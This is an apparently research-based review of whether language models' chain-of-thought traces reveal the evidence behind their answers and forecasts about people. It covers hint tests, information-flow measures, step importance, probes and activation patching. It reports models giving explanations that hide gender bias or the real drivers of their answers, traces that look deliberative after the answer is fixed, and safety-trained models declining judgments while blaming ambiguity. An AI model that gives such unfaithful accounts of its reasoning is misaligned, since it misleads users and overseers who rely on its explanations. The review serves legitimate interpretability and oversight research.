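| About her mother | 0.19 | 0.0003 | 100% |
| About her team | 0.20 | 0.0013 | 80% |
| That she is undecided | 0.15 | 0.0032 | 60% |
| About her partner's work | 0.22 | 0.0051 | 20% |
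| About rent | 0.29 | 0.0360 | 0% |

The correlation is −0.78, so the messages named in the traces tend to be the ones that matter least. One large effect dominates this correlation, and the smaller effects could be noise, so a tester should publish the table as well as the score.

Matton and colleagues found both failures in questions about people. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age and personal qualities, but none mentioned gender.

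In one medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. The patient's mental status on arrival affected the answer more than any other concept, with an effect of 0.32. None of the model's explanations mentioned it, but all of them mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. This is the same pattern as in Maya's traces, and a doctor who read the explanations would have checked the vital signs instead of the mental status.

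A third case shows a less obvious omission. The models read about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and had to say who was incompetent. They almost always chose "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. Yet when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The men's actions were just as ambiguous without that information, so ambiguity can't fully explain why the models had declined to choose. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models avoid judgments when a question mentions social identity. A forecaster could likewise give a cautious number because a history mentions someone's religion, but attribute its caution to a lack of evidence.

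Average faithfulness ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 on the social questions and from 0.30 to 0.50 on the medical ones. GPT-3.5 scored higher than two more capable models on both sets, but with 30 questions per set, the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. The scores also don't distinguish between types of unfaithfulness. GPT-3.5's unfaithful explanations more often concealed social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed the effect of safety training.

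### Does the information pass through the trace?

These tests require someone to choose which hint or concept to examine. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general account. Let *P* be the prompt, including any evidence, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters for the answer passes from *P* to *C* and from *C* to *A*. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it goes straight from *P* to *A*. They set three conditions for a faithful trace:

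- **Sufficiency.** *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, where *H* is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace.
- **Completeness.** *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0, where *I* is the additional information that the prompt gives about the answer once the trace is known.
- **Necessity.** *A* depends causally on *C*, so that altering the trace changes the answer.

Sufficiency here describes the trace, not whether Maya's messages justify the forecast. A trace can meet one condition and fail another. If the model would give 0.18 whatever the trace contained, a well-argued trace could be sufficient but not necessary. If the trace affects the forecast but the rent message also affects the forecast directly, the trace is necessary but not complete.

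To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the trace to a second model and calculate how uncertain that model is about the answer. For the other two conditions, they block parts of the input while the model produces its answer:

- *direct effect* = D(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *C*)), which is large if the answer changes when the model can't look back at the prompt
- *necessity score* = D(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*)), which is large if the answer changes when the model can't see the trace

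They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token of the prompt and the trace, then compare the total for the prompt with the total for the trace. This requires access to the model's weights.

They checked the measures on two open models whose answers had changed because of hints. Model judges found that Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and those of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order as the judges. The necessity score reversed the order, and the direct-effect score was unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. This is a weak check, because a measure that ranked two models at random would get the order right half the time. It also relies on model judges, with all the problems that Young found.

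A trace can meet all three conditions and still give false reasons for the answer. Suppose Maya's trace ends with "she won't leave her mother, so 0.18", and the model copies this number into its answer. The trace determines the answer, the history adds nothing, and changing the number in the trace would change the answer. But the model could have arrived at 0.18 because of the rent. We can use the information-flow account to detect evidence that bypassed the trace, but not to confirm that the reasons in the trace produced its conclusion.

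### Which steps matter

Readers of a long trace naturally look for the decisive step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues tested how well the text shows which step that is, in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). They define a step's importance as its *advantage*:

advantage of a step = *P*(final answer | trace up to and including the step) − *P*(final answer | trace before the step)

To estimate the probability of the final answer after each step, the researchers cut the trace there and had the model finish it 50 times. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed that probability by more than 0.1.

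One trace for a geometry problem contained two similar expressions of doubt. The first was about a possible error in the problem setup, and it didn't change the chance that the model would reach its final answer. The second was about a possible error in the coordinates of one point. It led the model to a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps were rare, at about 2% of steps for Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. Du and colleagues then asked four language models to act as judges and identify these steps from the text alone. The best judge did better than chance but reached only about a ninth of the score achievable given the noise in the estimates. After training on examples, the judges reached about half of the achievable score on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in a correct one.

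Most of these traces came from small models solving mathematics problems, and the judges were small too, so a stronger judge might find more. A step with a low advantage can also still be necessary. If a model is certain to work out a sum correctly, writing the sum down changes no probabilities, but the answer may still depend on that sum.

In an experiment closer to forecasting, the researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 everyday moral conflicts in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained a consequential step. The hint had mostly settled the answer before the trace began, although the model still wrote out its reasoning as usual. A strong message in someone's history could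 likewise settle a forecast early. A tester can check for this by restarting Maya's trace from several points. If the average forecast is already 0.18 after the first sentence, the later discussion of her mother contributed little.

Irrelevant text can also affect a trace without the trace showing how. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare in front of olympiad mathematics problems. On average, Qwen3.5-27B's traces became 43% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. On science questions, an unrelated earlier exchange shortened another model's traces by 74%. The researchers read a sample of traces and found at most a brief remark that the extra text was irrelevant.

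That remark is correct about the text's meaning but misleading about its effect. In another model, the extra text mostly shortened the part of the trace after the first candidate answer, where the model normally checks its work. The researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the extra text and in 46% with it. Most of a person's messages are irrelevant to any one question, so a long history might make a forecaster check less, and someone reading the trace would have no reason to suspect it.

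### From exam questions to a person's messages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed answer. Young's hint tests and those in the Redwood replication used multiple-choice exam questions, and Zaman and Srivastava used simpler reasoning questions with set options. Jia and colleagues checked their measures on science questions, and Rodionov and colleagues used mathematics and science. Matton and colleagues asked about people, but used multiple-choice questions with a short paragraph of facts. Only the moral conflicts used by Du and colleagues had no agreed way to solve them, and the model still chose between two verdicts.

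The percentages from hint tests are hard to apply to Maya. A hint names an answer outright, so a switch to that answer is easy to see, whereas a message about rent makes one outcome only somewhat less likely, and a tester needs many runs to detect its effect. A history may also contain thousands of messages, several of which repeat one another, and no trace could list every small influence. Traces may omit such weak evidence more often than they omit hints, but these omissions may also be less serious.

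Another difference could make omissions rarer. Many hints are illegitimate, such as a leaked answer, and training may have taught models not to mention using them, whereas the forecaster has to quote Maya's messages. But that requirement may also make it more likely to quote messages it didn't use, which hint tests don't measure.

A tester could reduce the uncertainty by adapting the hint test to histories. The tester would insert one new message, such as a complaint about the cost of living in the new city, into the histories of a few hundred people. They would average many runs for each person to find whose forecasts moved by at least 0.10 compared with an irrelevant insertion, then count how many of those people's traces give the new message as a reason. For relevant messages that didn't move the forecast, the tester would count how often the traces still give the message as a reason even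 though the model didn't use it.

### From a convincing trace to a grounded forecast

Suppose that Maya turns the job down. Someone who has read the trace might argue as follows:

1. The trace cites messages that Maya wrote, and they support a low forecast.
2. If a model cites messages in its trace, its forecast depended on them.
3. The forecast was right.
4. Without her messages, the model would probably have been wrong.
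5. So the forecast rests on her messages.

The first two premises lead to the conclusion directly, and the next two are meant to support it independently.

The first premise is the easiest to check. For Maya it is only half true, because two of the four citations give the wrong speaker or direction. The argument can still rest on the other two.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Matton and colleagues' results contradict as a general rule. The premise might still hold often enough for a citation to be useful evidence. How useful depends on how often the model cites messages it didn't use. Suppose it cites 90% of the relevant messages that affect its forecast and 70% of those that don't. If a message had an even chance of mattering beforehand, finding it cited raises that chance only to 56%. If the model cited only 10% of the relevant messages that don't affect its forecast,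 the chance would rise to 90%.

A trace that comes before the forecast doesn't necessarily report what drove it. Du and colleagues' results on moral conflicts suggest that a model's answer can be fixed before the model starts to write.

The third premise treats a probability as a yes or no. The forecast of 0.18 gave Maya an 82% chance of declining, and the forecast without her history gave her a 70% chance. Her decision to decline is therefore only 1.17 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, which is very slight evidence that her messages helped. The fourth premise also fails, because the model predicted that she would probably decline even without reading her messages.

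The conclusion is still true in this example, because Maya's history lowered the forecast from 0.30 to 0.18. But the argument for it relies on the wrong messages, which could mislead someone who acts on it. If Maya's mother also decided to move to the new city, a reader of the trace would expect the forecast to rise sharply, but the deletion test suggests it would hardly change. A fall in rents there would be more likely to raise the forecast, and nothing in the trace indicates this. The forecast also may not rest on anything particular to Maya, since a similar person's history produced 0.20.

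Wang examines an even stronger claim, that a good trace explains why the person decided as they did, and proposes four requirements for making it. Researchers should state what they claim to explain, such as which information a person attended to or how strongly they dislike losses; show that a weaker system couldn't have produced the same result; use a test suited to the claim; and limit the claim to the tasks and people they studied.

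The second requirement also works as a test of traces. In one weaker system, one model supplies a number and another invents reasons for it. A tester could imitate this system by giving a second model Maya's messages and the figure 0.18 and asking it to justify the figure. If readers find this justification as convincing as the original trace, even though the second model made no forecast, then the original's persuasiveness is no evidence that it describes how the model arrived at its forecast.

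The model's reasons for its prediction are easy to confuse with Maya's reasons for declining, because "she won't leave her mother" could be either. As Wang points out, people may lack direct access to the causes of their own choices and can give convincing reasons for choices that someone covertly manipulated. So Maya's agreement with the trace wouldn't establish why she declined.

### When the model needs the trace

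The strongest reply to this scepticism is that hint tests use hints too simple to need any reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, treats the trace as a place to work through a problem rather than an account of why the model gave its answer. METR argues that a model has little reason to write down a hint it can use immediately, but that if it has to work through the hint to use it, that work must appear somewhere in the trace.

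METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems that the models couldn't solve and whose answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical. The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. They gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002 in one clue, and hid it in an email exchange about a riddle in another. For each clue, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer without reasoning first. The three clues they took from earlier tests were trivial for every model by this measure.

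METR examined 21,272 traces involving clues that the models couldn't use without reasoning, and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than requiring the model to acknowledge the clue, because a trace passes if it contains every major step, even if it attributes the information to a dream. Models did not reliably acknowledge even complex clues. Another model that saw only the problem and the solver's output could still tell whether the solver had used a clue, correctly identifying 99.3% of the cases with a clue and 96.2% of those without one.

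METR had to use an unusual prompt to get models to rely on the clues, and that prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. Still, the difference between trivial and complex clues is large. It is also consistent with a study by Emmons and colleagues (2025), which Du and colleagues cite as finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

Predicting a person probably requires written reasoning only in part. In the cooperation game that Zhang, Ma and colleagues studied, the models' forecasts responded strongly to participants' promises even without reasoning. A plain statement of intent can therefore influence a forecast without a trace, like METR's trivial hints, and a complaint about rent most likely can too. In the German household survey, digital twins were about as accurate when they reasoned first as when they didn't, which also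 suggests that the models could do most of the task without a trace.

The forecaster has to combine other pieces of evidence. For example, Maya writes in one message that her sister is moving to the new city, and in another that she would follow her sister anywhere. The forecaster may also have to work out whether Maya's savings would cover the new rent, or notice that she has promised to stay before and then left. METR's result gives some reason to expect the trace to show such connections when they matter, although a model might make a simple one without writing it down.

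The tester can repeat METR's check on individual messages to find out which of Maya's evidence the model can use without a trace. The model makes two forecasts without writing a trace, one from the full history and one with the rent message deleted. If deleting the message still changes the forecast by about 0.11, the model doesn't need the trace to use it, so the message's absence from a trace is very weak evidence that the model ignored it. If the two messages about her sister change the forecast only when the model can reason first, a trace that never connects them is fairly good evidence that the model didn't make the connection.

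## What internal activity shows about the evidence a model uses

Anyone who can run a copy of the forecasting model can record the numbers it computes while it reads Maya's messages and writes its trace. These numbers may contain information that isn't in the trace.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called *activations*. In some models with about 8 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from these numbers. To build a probe for whether a user is a student, a researcher runs the model on many conversations with known students and non-students, and records the activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on at a chosen layer. The researcher then looks for weights that make

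score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

high for students and low for everyone else, and tests the result on new conversations. The language model itself doesn't change. Researchers keep the classifier simple because a powerful one might work out the answer by itself, and its success would then say little about the model.

### Reading a user's attributes

An early example is TalkTuner, a 2024 dashboard that showed people a chatbot's guesses about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change the guesses. Its developers trained probes on Llama-2-Chat, using conversations in which a language model played users with these attributes. The published probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

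The text alone may explain these scores. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short sequences from the same conversations, without any activations, and it reached 0.92 to 0.98. Garg calls this the *floor* and measures a probe by how much of the remaining distance it covers:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. Garg set it to 1 for these conversations. All the published scores fell within the floor's margin of error, so they can't show whether the model had inferred anything about its users.

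A probe is more convincing if it still works on a different kind of text. Garg also checked earlier probes that detect whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a text classifier with the same training scored 0.49. The probes thus closed 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score of 1.

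Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users state from what their topics suggest. They trained probes on opening messages in which users either stated an attribute, such as their race, or gave no information about it. They applied the probes to 14,000 template-based conversations with three open models. After six rounds about things stereotypically associated with Asian people, such as miso soup, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

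When asked direct questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Their answers to other requests sometimes did reveal an assumption about the user's group. When a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stereotypes could also outweigh what users had said about themselves. For several groups, including users who had introduced themselves as white, Gemma's probe predicted the group that matched the stereotype more often (56.4% to 74.2% of the time) than the one they had stated (23.9% to 39.3%). A forecaster with the same fault might give Maya's hobbies more weight than her description of herself.

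Probes trained on explicit statements, however, can be a poor guide to what a model infers from natural conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, built similar probes for Llama 3.1 8B and compared their predictions with the model's own multiple-choice answers about its users. The probes had an F1 of 0.99 on artificial conversations with explicit cues but only 0.43 on natural ones.

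It also matters whether a probe targets the model's assumption about a user or the user's actual attribute, because the assumption can be wrong. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, compared the two using PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had also completed a survey. They had the model write an imaginary biography or obituary of the user to find its assumption about the user's gender. They then trained a decoder, a second language model, to answer questions about the first model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched the model's assumption in 73% of cases and the person's reported gender in 61%. Asking the model directly gave the reported gender in 56%.

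### Readable information and used information

A probe can read information that has no effect on the output. Activations preserve a lot of the input, and a probe will use anything in them that correlates with its target. According to *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it.

Choi and colleagues found a similar gap between two versions of their decoder, one using activations from a single middle layer and the other using activations from every layer. The two versions predicted users' attributes about equally well. But when the researchers adjusted the activations until each decoder's prediction changed, the model's behaviour changed much more with the every-layer decoder than with the single-layer one.

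Testing whether a model uses the evidence reflected in its activations requires an intervention. A researcher can shift the activations in a chosen direction, or use *activation patching*, which replaces them with activations from a run with different evidence. If the output changes, the altered activations can influence it.

Holmov and colleagues trained a system to do this kind of copying. One run of a model processes a conversation, and the system compresses its activations at one layer into 128 numbers. A second run of the same model gets these numbers but not the conversation, and the system learns to make it give the same answers about the user. The researchers then shifted the numbers from the average for one group towards the average for another, such as from male to female. On Llama, this changed 78% of the answers about that attribute. A shift of the same size changed 21% when they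 computed it from the raw activations, and 13% when they chose its direction at random.

The edit was not very precise, since it also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. Only about a fifth of the content of the 128 numbers was specific to the user, and the rest described a default user who was male, European and middle-income. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses its representation of the user even when little of that representation comes from the user's own messages.

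Other researchers look for the components that carry the information. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) scores attention heads, which move information between tokens, by their causal effect on text that suits a user's profile. Some of the same heads can affect text for users with similar profiles, so a head's effect on text for one person may not be specific to that person.

### An intervention in full

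*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) traces the effect of a cue in the conversation through the model's activations to its output. GPT-4o wrote matched dialogues for 50 scenarios. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a cue associated with a group, such as a food or a cultural reference, but never named the group. The nine groups were defined by race, gender or age. In the neutral version, fillers replaced the cues and the topics stayed the same. Both versions ended with a request for five film recommendations.

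The researchers first used activation patching to find the layers through which the cues affected the output. At those layers, they measured the difference between the two versions:

Δ*A* = activations with the cues − activations without them

This difference tended to be larger in scenarios where the recommendations changed more. For cues associated with Black users, the correlation between the difference and the change in the films' plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across five models. For cues associated with white users, which didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, the correlation was at most 0.34.

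The intervention used dialogues with two kinds of cue, such as race and age. For each kind, the researchers averaged Δ*A* over many dialogues to get a typical direction, *v*, and removed what it shared with the direction for the other cue. While the model wrote its recommendations, they replaced its activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − α(*v*·*h*)*v*.

Setting α to 1 deletes the part of *h* that lies along *v*. With α at 5 and cues about race and age, the share of films in Qwen3-8B's lists that GPT-4o associated with the racial group fell by 0.128, or about two thirds of a film in a list of five. An edit of the same size in a random direction changed the share by 0.001, so disturbing the activations wasn't enough to produce the effect. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points, so the edit left most of their general knowledge intact.

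The 0.128 probably overstates how much the model normally relied on this direction, because the edit at α = 5 reverses the component along *v* and makes it four times as large, rather than just removing it.

The edits also differed in how much they changed the other cue's influence. The table shows four examples, each at the strength that reduced the targeted share most.

| Model and cues | Direction edited | Change in share of targeted films | Change in share of films linked to the other cue |
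|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, race and gender | Gender | −0.169 | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B, race and gender | Race | −0.030 | +0.002 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | Age | −0.024 | +0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | −0.130 | −0.104 |

In 18 such tests, the targeted share fell significantly in seven, and the other share stayed the same in only three of those.

The experiment by Yan and colleagues shows that the cue affects the recommendations through activations that researchers can find and alter. It can't establish whether the models first inferred the user's race and then chose films to match, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that they did. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may instead get films about Black culture because of the topic.

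A tester could use activation patching on Maya's forecast. The tester would run the model on her full history, which gives 0.18, and then on a version with an irrelevant message in place of the one about rent, which gives 0.29. The tester would then repeat the first run with some activations copied from the second. Suppose that copying them at a few positions in a middle layer raises the forecast to 0.26. Those activations can then account for about 73% of the message's effect (0.08 ÷ 0.11).

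The choice of activations matters because the last layer's activations determine the output, so copying all of them would automatically produce 0.29. The tester would also need a control that copies activations from a run in which an unrelated message has changed.

Input ablation has already shown that the rent message affects the model's prediction. If researchers can identify both a representation of Maya's finances and a stereotype about people who complain about money, patching could help show, for example, which of them the message works through.

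### Answers that the model reaches early

Activations can also show when an answer forms. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps of reasoning. The researchers cut each trace at many points and predicted the model's eventual answer in three ways:

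- A probe used the activations up to the cut.
- The model had to answer immediately, without finishing its trace.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text up to the cut and named the answer it indicated, or replied that it couldn't tell.

Probes that used a single token's activations performed near chance. The successful probes learned which parts of the trace to give more weight.

On the recall questions, the probe and the immediate answers were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the text revealed the answer. On the science questions, the probe, the immediate answers and the text reader all started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text reader improved.

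| Model | Difference on recall questions | Difference on hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call a trace *performative* if it still looks like deliberation when the model is already confident. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In one performative trace, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

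The text reader could decline to guess, so its caution may explain some of the gap. But much of the later text also added little to accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident cut token use by 68% on recall questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

A model can still change its answer after the probe becomes highly confident in one option. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence before the model wrote about a difference between two versions of the language and changed its answer. Signs of reconsideration like this were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was less confident, so they often reflect real uncertainty. But their timing didn't consistently match changes in the probe's confidence, so the word "wait" doesn't reliably mark the point where the model's answer changed.

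If a probe can predict the model's forecast of 0.18 for Maya before the first word of the trace, quoting the message about her mother later in the trace probably didn't affect the forecast. But the model had read the message before it started writing, so it may have used the message to form the forecast, or it may not have used it at all. The probe shows roughly when the forecast formed, but the tester still has to alter the messages or the activations to find out which messages affected it.

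Boppana and colleagues tested only exam questions with four options, so their results don't show how early a forecast about a person would form.

### Closed models and real people

All these methods need access to a model's activations, and interventions also need a way to change them. Developers have this access to their own models, while outsiders have it for open-weight models but usually not for the strongest commercial ones. Anthropic reports in its Transformer Circuits Thread that it trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions revealed traits of users, such as gender, and Anthropic applied the method to models including Claude Opus 4.6. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the descriptions need checking too. *Predictive Concept Decoders*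 (2025) describes a related system that compresses activations into a short list of concepts and uses the list to answer questions. The system can detect users' attributes and secret hints, so it could help with hint tests when the trace doesn't mention the hint.

Much of this research also involves no real people. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) based its probes on 406 character profiles. A language model answered a personality questionnaire in the role of each character, such as Tony Soprano. The paper acknowledges that answers from real people would be better. Holmov and colleagues used real conversations but had no information about the users to check the model's assumptions against.

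Soni, Chitale and colleagues, in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, used activations to predict people's psychological characteristics from their writing. This can show that activations contain useful information about an author. But a separate predictor makes the prediction, so the method doesn't show whether a language model would use that information in its own forecast.

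Few studies combine internal measurements with forecasts about real people and check those forecasts against what happened. Choi and colleagues' work on PRISM comes fairly close because it compares activations with people's survey answers. But those answers describe attributes the participants already had, such as gender, while the forecast about Maya concerns a choice she hasn't made yet. Choi and colleagues also tested their interventions on invented self-descriptions rather than the PRISM conversations, so the study doesn't show whether changing what the model assumes about a real person would improve its predictions about that person.
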